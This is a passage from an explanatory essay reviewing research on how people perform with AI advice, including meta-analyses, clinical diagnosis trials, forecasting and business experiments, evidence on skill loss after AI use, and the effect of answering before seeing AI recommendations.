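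The kind of task also mattered. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when they had to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They did somewhat better than either alone when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that figure is based on only 34 results and is not clearly different from zero. Asking a chatbot for options is closer to creation than asking it for a verdict, so this is slightly encouraging for people who use it that way, though they still have to choose among the options.

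Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. The pairs again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

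The second finding is less certain than the first because it comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments. In the other experiments, the researchers didn't report how the AI did alone. Those who did may have chosen tasks that an AI can do without help, which would make the human contribution look smaller than it usually is.

Even the first result may be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular use. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models were probably well behind those of late 2026.

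The researchers also relied heavily on AI for the analysis. GPT-6.1 Sol screened the papers, and GPT-6 Astra read them and extracted the figures. Claude Fable 5.1 then checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and it found no wrong figures. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and call this a sanity check rather than proof that the system is reliable.

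Medical evidence on language models is much thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model, but could pool only two to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether the models improved or reduced accuracy.

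Two studies that used broader scores for diagnosis and treatment found an average gain of 4.9 percentage points, but by the pooled estimate, a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. With so few studies, the individual trials are more informative than the average.

### Doctors with a chatbot

The most recent model in these diagnostic trials is OpenAI's GPT-5, which is no longer the company's strongest. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without GPT-5's suggestions. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. The figure for GPT-5 alone was 77.1%.

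The doctors in the AI group gave a first answer before they saw the suggestion, and only 25.4% of these answers were right, compared with 37.2% in the other group. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally able, so perhaps the AI group put less effort into answers they knew they could revise. Their 20-point lead over the other group is therefore a better estimate of the benefit than their 32-point gain over their own first answers.

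In 178 cases, a doctor's first diagnosis was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors adopted the right diagnosis in 85 of these cases (48%). They changed only one of 69 right first answers to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion.

Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that the AI rarely caused errors. This is encouraging, but the 69 cases seem to include some in which GPT-5 was right and could not have misled anyone. The published percentages imply that the AI group gave about 270 answers. About a quarter of their first answers were right, which is about 68, so 69 is roughly the total number of right first answers. Even if GPT-5 was wrong in only a third of the 69 cases, it misled doctors in only about 4% of the cases it got wrong.

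On the same figures, the doctors would have scored a little over 90%, far better than GPT-5 alone, if they had kept every right first answer and accepted every right suggestion. Complementarity was therefore possible in this trial, but the doctors missed it almost entirely through under-reliance. Most of the experiments on automation bias tested the opposite mistake, over-reliance.

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost no benefit. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and a medical reference service, and half could also use ChatGPT running GPT-4. The median score, which included marks for reasoning, was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4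 alone had a median score of 92%.

The "GPT-4 alone" result involved some human work. The researchers refined the prompt over several attempts, and clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised what mattered. The physicians in the trial had to write their own prompts and received no training. The AI's score therefore shows what GPT-4 could do for someone who knew how to write a good prompt, and many users don't know how.

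*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a follow-up by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, used the same cases and scoring but gave GPT-4 long instructions. GPT-4 produced its own analysis, compared it with the physician's, and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the rest saw it afterwards. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources.

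Some of the improvement from 75% to 82% may have come from looking at the case again, because the same physicians gave both sets of answers and none of them got a second try without AI. The AI also lowered the physician's score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of the cases where it gave a second opinion.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
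|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 10% |
| Everett and colleagues, custom GPT-4, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | about 60% |
| Everett and colleagues, custom GPT-4, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | about 80% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | about 50% |

The last column shows how far the AI moved doctors from their unaided score towards its own. GPT-4 alone scored about as well in Everett's trial as in Goh's, so the larger gain in Everett's trial probably came from how the physicians used it, not from a better model. Doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of these trials.

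Everett and colleagues also found, in a sample of 58 cases, that the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% when the AI had. The researchers had designed the system to analyse each case independently, but it seems to have built on the physician's answer, which would make its agreement weaker evidence than it looked.

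The same gap between people and models appears among laypeople. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, and those who used a language model did clearly worse than the model alone.

### When real patients are involved

Written cases test reasoning in isolation. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) points out that they leave out much of what doctors do. Trials in clinics come closer to measuring what patients care about.

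*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes two studies of a decision-support system based on a language model in Kenyan primary care. In the first, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of these ended up in the final record. But the system fully removed an existing risk in 118 consultations. In the second study, a randomized trial with 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days about as often with the system as without it.

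These results are reasonably consistent if the harm and the benefit roughly cancelled out. It's also possible that most patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did, in which case even a large improvement in decisions would hardly lower the failure rate.

AI has a better record in detecting things in images. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial in which radiologists screened about 106,000 women for breast cancer, with or without support from AI (an image-reading system, not a chatbot). Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the reduced reading doesn't seem to have led radiologists to miss more cases.

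Sánchez concludes that AI helps with detection but not with open-ended diagnosis. He bases the claim about diagnosis on Goh's trial, which he calls the only randomized one of its kind. The GPT-5 trial in nephrology, which also tested open-ended diagnosis, is now evidence against that claim.

### Forecasts and business decisions

Forecasts are useful for this research because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. Some used GPT-4 Turbo told to reason like a highly accurate forecaster. Others used GPT-4 Turbo told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, which are how often similar events happen. The control group used an older model that gave no numerical forecasts.

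Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. It's surprising that the deliberately flawed assistant helped so much. Perhaps talking a question through was useful in itself, or even a biased estimate kept people from making wild guesses. One of the six questions had an unusually large effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, so the quality of the advice probably mattered.

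A 2025 study in *Harvard Business Review* had a much less favourable result. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia one month ahead. After making a private forecast, some discussed the question with colleagues and others consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could then revise their forecast. On average, the ChatGPT group raised their forecasts by about $5 and the discussion group lowered theirs by about $2. The ChatGPT group also became more confident, and their forecasts turned out worse.

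Unlike the usual three comparisons, this study compared AI with other people. For the shop owner this may be the most practical comparison, since an evening with a chatbot could replace a talk with her accountant. But all the forecasts were about Nvidia's shares. If the price had risen sharply instead, the more optimistic group would have looked better, so the result is weak evidence that colleagues generally give better advice. The increase in confidence is more worrying, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of next month's share price.

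Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a set of tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with access to it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that raters judged over 40% better.

The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone suggested the wrong answer, but the interviews contained the details needed to correct it. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer. With GPT-4, 70% did, and only 60% of those who also received a short introduction to using it.

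The researchers called this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged frontier". The two kinds of task looked about equally hard, so consultants couldn't easily tell when to stop relying on the model. The shop owner's question is much like the harder task. Her budget might look fine in a spreadsheet, but something her best employee said last week might show that it won't work.

The closest experiment to her situation took place in Kenya, where Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI mentor and the rest a standard business guide. The mentor ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. Over about five months, it had no effect on average revenue and profit, but it raised them by 15% to 20% for owners whose businesses were already doing well and lowered them by 8% to 10% for those whose businesses were struggling. The ranges reflect different versions of the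 working paper.

An early version of the paper suggested that struggling owners asked about harder problems. A later version put more weight on which advice they followed. They tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, which can easily lose money for a small shop. Under either explanation, access to the same model helped some people and hurt others. Differences between subgroups can arise by chance, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But owners in this experiment were spending their own money, unlike the participants in almost every other study here.

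### Why the results differ

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when it is wrong. This would explain why people did so well with the bird images and fell short of the AI on the hotel reviews. It would also explain the Kenyan results, if owners who run their shops well can recognise bad business advice.

If so, people have most to gain from an AI when they are least able to choose among its answers. The kidney specialists' trial only partly fits this. The specialists were much less accurate than GPT-5, but it rarely misled them, and their main problem was failing to recognise good suggestions. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also gave too little weight to an AI's information.

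People might learn to tell good advice from bad if they found out afterwards which answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants this feedback. In a typical study, people did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback.

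The pairs did somewhat better in the experiments with feedback, but the difference was uncertain. It was clearer when the AI also explained its answers.

| AI explained its answers | Pair compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 |

An AI's explanation may help only people who can find out how far to trust it. If they never see the right answer, the explanation may only make a wrong one more convincing. This could help explain why the two meta-analyses disagree. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one.

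The format of an explanation could matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved physicians' accuracy, although physicians who received advice did better overall. None of the papers Berger and colleagues examined varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may have produced the difference.

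The shop owner may wait years for feedback on her decision, so the experiments that gave participants no feedback may be a fair guide to her situation, even if they underestimate what people could achieve with practice.

People also differ in how much they know that the AI doesn't. The consultants who worked without GPT-4 did well because they closely read the interview notes, which contained the decisive evidence. The executives and ChatGPT had little to add to each other's views of Nvidia. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where a scientist and a model may rely on the same literature and share its mistakes.

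When people know something the AI doesn't, consulting it may not be the best way to use that knowledge. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes research by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, who used a formula to combine diagnoses from physicians and five language models instead of letting them confer. Across more than 2,000 written cases, the mixed groups were the most accurate, so the physicians' answers clearly contained information that the models lacked. But this method requires people to answer without seeing the AI's answer, and a shop owner consulting a chatbot has usually lost that independence within a few messages.

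Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more, and came closer to complementarity, when they and the AI did different parts of a task. However, the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in many other ways, and only three experiments in the earlier meta-analysis had divided it. The owner could have a chatbot set out the costs while she estimates how many of her customers would visit the new shop, so that each does the part it is better placed to do.

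Finally, researchers who plant errors in an AI's advice decide how often it is wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The break-even formula implies that the size of such a drop depends largely on the error rate the researchers choose.

Trials with a model's own errors have given better results, as in nephrology. But in the Kenyan clinics, more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final record, so people can miss such errors too. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment falls in between, because GPT-4 made the mistakes by itself but on a task that the researchers had chosen to elicit them.

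### What better models change

It makes sense to defer more often to a more accurate AI. In the earlier lease example, a 5% chance of losing £40,000 justified paying a solicitor £500 to check. If the chance falls to 1%, the expected loss is £400, so the check costs more than it saves on average. The shop owner might still want it, because she can't afford to lose £40,000 even once. She would also need a way to know that the error rate was 1%.

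The value of her own judgement changes at the same time. Suppose again that she is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. When the two agree, she has nothing to choose. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and her results depend on how often she picks the right one. Let h be her accuracy, p the AI's, and s the share of disagreements in which she chooses correctly. Her accuracy with the AI is

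hp + s × [h(1 − p) + (1 − h)p]

The first term is the share of questions that both get right, and the amount in square brackets is the share on which they disagree. She beats her own unaided score if s is greater than h(1 − p) divided by the amount in brackets. She beats the AI alone if s is greater than (1 − h)p divided by the same amount.

| AI's accuracy | Correct choices needed to beat herself alone | Correct choices needed to beat the AI alone | Most she could add to the AI's score |
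|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 37% | 63% | 14 points |
| 95% | 11% | 89% | 3.5 points |
| 99% | 2% | 98% | 0.7 points |

As an AI improves, it becomes very easy for a person to do better with its advice than alone, but very hard for her to improve on its answers. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, she can choose badly in most disagreements and still do far better than she would alone. But to improve on its answers, she would have to choose correctly in 98 disagreements out of 100, and overruling it a little too often would make the results worse than the AI's answers alone.

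This is the strongest argument for simply adopting the AI's answers. It also fits Amin and colleagues' conclusion that an improving AI will eventually do better alone than with its users unless they learn to use it better. The 2026 meta-analysis provides no evidence that better models have brought complementarity closer, though it pooled different studies from the 2024 one and can't show a trend on its own.

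The argument against deferring completely to the AI is that its remaining errors may matter more than she would expect from how few there are. The calculation depends on the AI's errors being unrelated to hers, but a strong model may fail mainly on questions that are hard for everyone. If she is wrong on most of those too, she and the AI will often agree on a wrong answer. If the model is fluent, its mistakes could also come with more convincing reasons than a weak model's would. And if errors are rarer, she would have fewer reminders to check.

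These worries are plausible, but the trials here provide little direct evidence for them. None of them compared how many errors people caught with a weaker and a stronger model under otherwise identical conditions. The GPT-5 trial is mildly reassuring, because doctors seldom gave up a right answer for a wrong one. But those doctors had committed to an answer beforehand and knew the field well, and both could have protected them.

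The table also applies only when the person and the AI are answering the same question with the same facts. Most experiments meet this condition because researchers put everything relevant on the page. In real decisions, a person may know things that she has never written down and would not think to mention. A model that is right 99% of the time on written cases may be right much less often when a business owner forgets to say that her best employee is about to leave. Better reasoning would help the model prompt her for details about her staff, but she would still have to supply them.

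Parts of her decision have no correct answer, however good the model is. A chatbot might one day forecast the second shop's takings more accurately than she or her accountant could. But she would still have to decide how much of her savings she is willing to risk and whether she wants to spend the next five years running two shops.

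## What happens to judgement when the AI is taken away

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people who supervise a mostly automated job lose the practice that kept them good at doing it themselves. They still have to step in when the machine can't handle a situation, so she argued that they need more training than before. The same could happen to a shop owner who has a chatbot draw up all her budgets and only checks them herself. After two years, she may be slower to notice that one of them leaves out insurance.

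### Less effort, worse results and lost skill

Claims that AI makes people worse at thinking often fail to distinguish three effects. People may put less effort into a task while the AI is helping, do worse without it soon afterwards, or lose a skill for months or years.

To show reduced effort, researchers only need to compare people working with an AI to people working without one. Reduced effort is not evidence of harm, because people usually use tools to save effort, which is called cognitive offloading.

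To show that people do worse soon after using AI, researchers have to take the AI away and give the same test to people who never had it. *Borrowed or kept?* (2026), which describes an essay-writing experiment of this kind, explains that comparing careful users with careless ones shows which way of using AI is better, but not whether the careless users would have been better off never using it.

A lasting loss of skill is the hardest effect to show. Researchers have to measure the skill before people start using the AI, let them use it for a long time, then remove it and test them again after a delay. They also need a comparison group over the same period, because people get bored or fall out of practice for other reasons. And they have to distinguish losing a skill from never having learned it, since a student who lets a chatbot do her algebra homework may fail the exam because she never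 learned the algebra.

### Fractions and reading after GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested for the short-term effect in 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others worked alone. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

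The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve unaided. Pay didn't depend on the score, and wrong answers carried no penalty. Participants could skip any problem, and Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

In the second experiment, participants took a short pretest, worked on 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then worked on three more without it. The third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. After one pretest question, participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5 and then three without it.

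| Results on the final three problems | Solved, after using GPT-5 | Solved, never had GPT-5 | Skipped, after using GPT-5 | Skipped, never had GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People with GPT-5 did better than the others while they could use it, but once it was taken away, they solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though this difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment. In each experiment, the increase in skipping was about half the size of the drop in problems solved. Giving up could therefore explain up to about half of the drop, if people could have solved the problems they skipped.

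The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass this check by copying its answers. About 26% of those working alone dropped out of the analysis, compared with 3% of those with GPT-5. So roughly a quarter of the remaining GPT-5 group would probably have failed the check without it. If they solved almost none of the final problems, they could account for the whole gap of 17 percentage points. Liu and colleagues recognised this, and in the second experiment they screened participants with the pretest, before anyone had used GPT-5. The gap in that experiment was six points.

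After the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the GPT-5 group how they had used it.

| Main use of GPT-5 | Share of group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use GPT-5, and different kinds of people may have made different choices, so we cannot conclude that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe. Those who ignored GPT-5 had much the same experience as the group that never had it, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with that group's 77%. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less motivated from the start.

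Missed practice is a milder explanation than damage. People without GPT-5 had just worked through 11 fraction problems, while people who copied its answers had practised much less. Those who asked for answers solved 11 percentage points fewer of the final problems than of the pretest problems, but this drop may partly reflect difficulty, because each pretest problem took one step and two of the three final ones took more. Another group that spent the same ten minutes on something unrelated would have helped to separate missed practice from damage. Missed practice is still harmful for a student, but it matters less for an adult who has known how to add fractions for thirty years.

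Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. An AI that answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Participants took the final test immediately after losing GPT-5, so some may simply have been annoyed. The researchers say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

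### A tutor that gave hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested the difference between answers and hints more directly in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), by deciding which students got which. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of a term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

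One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains that a third had GPT Tutor, also based on GPT-4, which gave hints instead of answers and drew on material from teachers.

On the practice problems, students using GPT Base got grades 48% higher than those using textbooks and notes, and students using GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

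So the tutor more than doubled practice grades, but once it was taken away, students did about as well as if they had never used it. Neither the students nor their teachers could have learned this from the practice grades. The trial is good evidence that the design of an AI tool affects how well people do without it afterwards, but it doesn't show that withholding answers was enough by itself, because the teachers' material may have helped too.

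These students were learning new material, so the trial measured how much they failed to learn rather than any loss of skills they already had. Some evidence suggests that such harm to learning can last. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool to help people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could answer, and they did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. But the analysis compared different periods, and much else in students' lives changed over those ten years.

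### Four weeks of talking about fake news

The conversations with GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's conspiracy beliefs for months, which shows that an AI can correct a false belief. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such conversations also teach people to spot falsehoods themselves. Sixty-seven people completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged whether four news headlines, shown with images, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

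Talking to GPT-4o raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But on the new items that followed, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. They recognised real news about as well as before but were much worse at recognising fakes.

Participants made those judgements within minutes of using GPT-4o, so the result is not clear evidence of a skill fading over a month. The judgements they made at the start of each session are a better test of lasting loss, because they had spent two weeks away from the system before each later session. Accuracy on these fell by 6.8 points between the first session and the last, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The study therefore gives some evidence that people do worse straight after using an AI, but much less evidence that they lose the skill.

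Rani and colleagues suggest that participants may have come to depend on GPT-4o during each session, or may have been tired. They acknowledge that they had no group that judged the news without AI. Such a group might also have got worse by the third session, because they were bored or the later items were harder.

Many participants thought they were learning. In the first and last sessions, the researchers asked them whether the AI had taught them to identify false information. Eighteen of the 67 were sceptical at first and grew more confident in it, and another 12 were positive throughout. One participant complained at first that the AI didn't cite its sources, but four weeks later credited it with teaching them to compare several credible ones. Rani and colleagues say that the 18 felt more able while their performance declined, but the decline is an average for all 67, so some of the 18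 may have improved.

The researchers classified another 14 people as having become more dependent on the AI. One of them said that the AI had checked the sources, so "I was fairly passive in this process". This classification is rather loose, because the researchers also quote the same person as an example of growing scepticism. Even so, participants' impressions were a poor guide to their progress. Nearly half believed the AI was teaching them something, but as a group they showed no improvement in unaided accuracy.

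### Doctors who stopped using AI

Colonoscopy provides evidence about people who already have a skill. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the video. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that, after four Polish centres started using AI, 19 experienced doctors there found fewer growths when working without it than they had before.

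Sánchez reports that in the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

Each doctor had done more than 2,000 procedures, so they had already learned the skill. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* also reports that, once the AI was in use, the centres chose at random which colonoscopies would use it, so the doctors couldn't choose which patients to examine without it. But the centres didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI was introduced, and Sánchez notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the drop.

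Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of a similar system. They analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
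|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The two measures differ somewhat, but a loss that large looks unlikely for the experienced Norwegian doctors, though a smaller one is possible. They also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

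Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors were no longer using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI.

The doctors in the Polish study may have looked less carefully without AI rather than lost their skill. According to Scientific American, the researchers think continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, says more research is needed to confirm the effect.

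### Surveys and brain recordings

Two other well-known studies from 2025 provide weaker evidence. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. At most this shows reduced effort during a task, and people do not reliably report their own thinking. The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator, for example, remembered cues that had never appeared. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), a study of students, also found less engagement, but it relied entirely on self-reports, which it lists as a limitation.

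*PAUSE* describes another study, of 666 people, in which Michael Gerlich found that those who used AI tools more tended to show weaker critical thinking. AI use may have weakened their critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking critically may also use AI more.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no help. After three sessions, 18 participants returned for a fourth, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting them. Some of these effects seemed to persist when they wrote unaided, and the researchers called the result "cognitive debt".

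In a published critique of the preprint, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. They also object that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they corrected for doing so many. The researchers counted a brain connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall.

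Only the fourth session could show what happens when ChatGPT is taken away, and it had the fewest participants. They all wrote on topics they had already written about, but nobody used the same tool as before, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of switching tools from that of familiarity with the topic. Stanković and colleagues also found that the preprint's discussion of this session reverses the direction of the quoting results it reports.

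The quoting result from the earlier sessions is more solid, but it is less worrying than it sounds, because people will find it harder to quote a sentence they didn't compose. Those who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who had no help, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people build up more debt the more work they hand over.

### When losing a skill does no harm

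Even if people lose skills to AI, the loss may not matter as long as the tool is reliable and available whenever they need it, and nothing else they do depends on the skill. The shop owner probably can't work out a square root by hand, and this doesn't hurt her business. Liu and colleagues point out that for children, other learning often does depend on the skill. A calculator can add fractions, but a child who never learns to add them will struggle with algebra.

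The reply also fails when someone still has to catch the tool's errors. Suppose a chatbot checks the owner's budgets and misses 10 of every 100 serious mistakes. She reads the budgets too and catches six of those 10, so four get through. After a year of leaving the work to the chatbot, she catches only three, and seven get through. The chatbot is as accurate as before, so she can't detect the decline by looking at its record.

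A better chatbot could make up for this. If a new version overlooks only five mistakes in 100 and she still catches 30% of them, 3.5 get through, which is slightly better than before her skill declined. But if she stops catching any, five get through, which is more than with the old chatbot and her old skill.

Checking also takes persistence. An owner who knows how to read a lease may still give up on page ten if she is used to getting answers in seconds. If Liu and colleagues are right about persistence, people could become worse at catching errors even before they lose any skill.

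Bainbridge proposed more training for the people who supervise machines. For the owner, this could mean drawing up every fourth budget herself before she looks at the chatbot's version, which would take up some of the time the chatbot saves. If she decides the practice isn't worth the time, she should stop counting her own glance at the figures as a check and pay her accountant to look at the budgets that matter.

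## Ways of consulting an AI that protect judgement

If the owner draws up a budget before looking at the chatbot's version, she keeps her skill in practice and has her own figures to compare with the chatbot's, which may help her notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this method and several others for making people less likely to accept bad advice. Most take time or effort, and some can also make people reject good advice.

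### Answering before seeing the advice

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke up in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

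GPT-4 drafted the advice. The researcher then revised it so that half matched the answers of a panel of seven experts and half contained one plausible mistake. One group recorded an answer before seeing the advice and could then change it. A second group saw the advice with the scenario, answered, and could then reconsider. A third group had no AI.

| | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
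| Right plan and reason when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right plan and reason when the advice was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied wrong advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the advice was wrong, trainees who saw it before answering did worse than those with no AI, while those who answered first did about as well. Answering first seems to have prevented most of the harm. Trainees who answered first also spent somewhat less time on the task than those who saw the advice first.

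However, someone who has written down an answer may start to defend it, and confirmation bias could lead her to dismiss contradictory advice even when it is right. Trainees who answered first replaced a wrong answer with the right one in 19.5% of the cases where the advice was right. The published rates imply that they corrected between about a third and a half of their initial wrong answers in those cases, so they rejected a good deal of useful advice. But trainees who saw the right advice before answering did hardly any better, so commitment to a first answer may not have been the reason.

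A short calculation shows when answering first is worthwhile. Let g be the accuracy it gains when the AI is wrong, d the accuracy it loses when the AI is right, and p the probability that the AI is right. It improves overall accuracy if (1 − p)g is greater than pd, which means

p < g / (g + d)

In Yan's experiment, g was 16.2 percentage points and d was 1.0, so answering first would help if the AI was right less than about 94% of the time. But the estimate of d is very uncertain. At the unfavourable end of Yan's confidence interval, the loss from answering first when the AI was right would be about 12 points, and answering first would help only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time.

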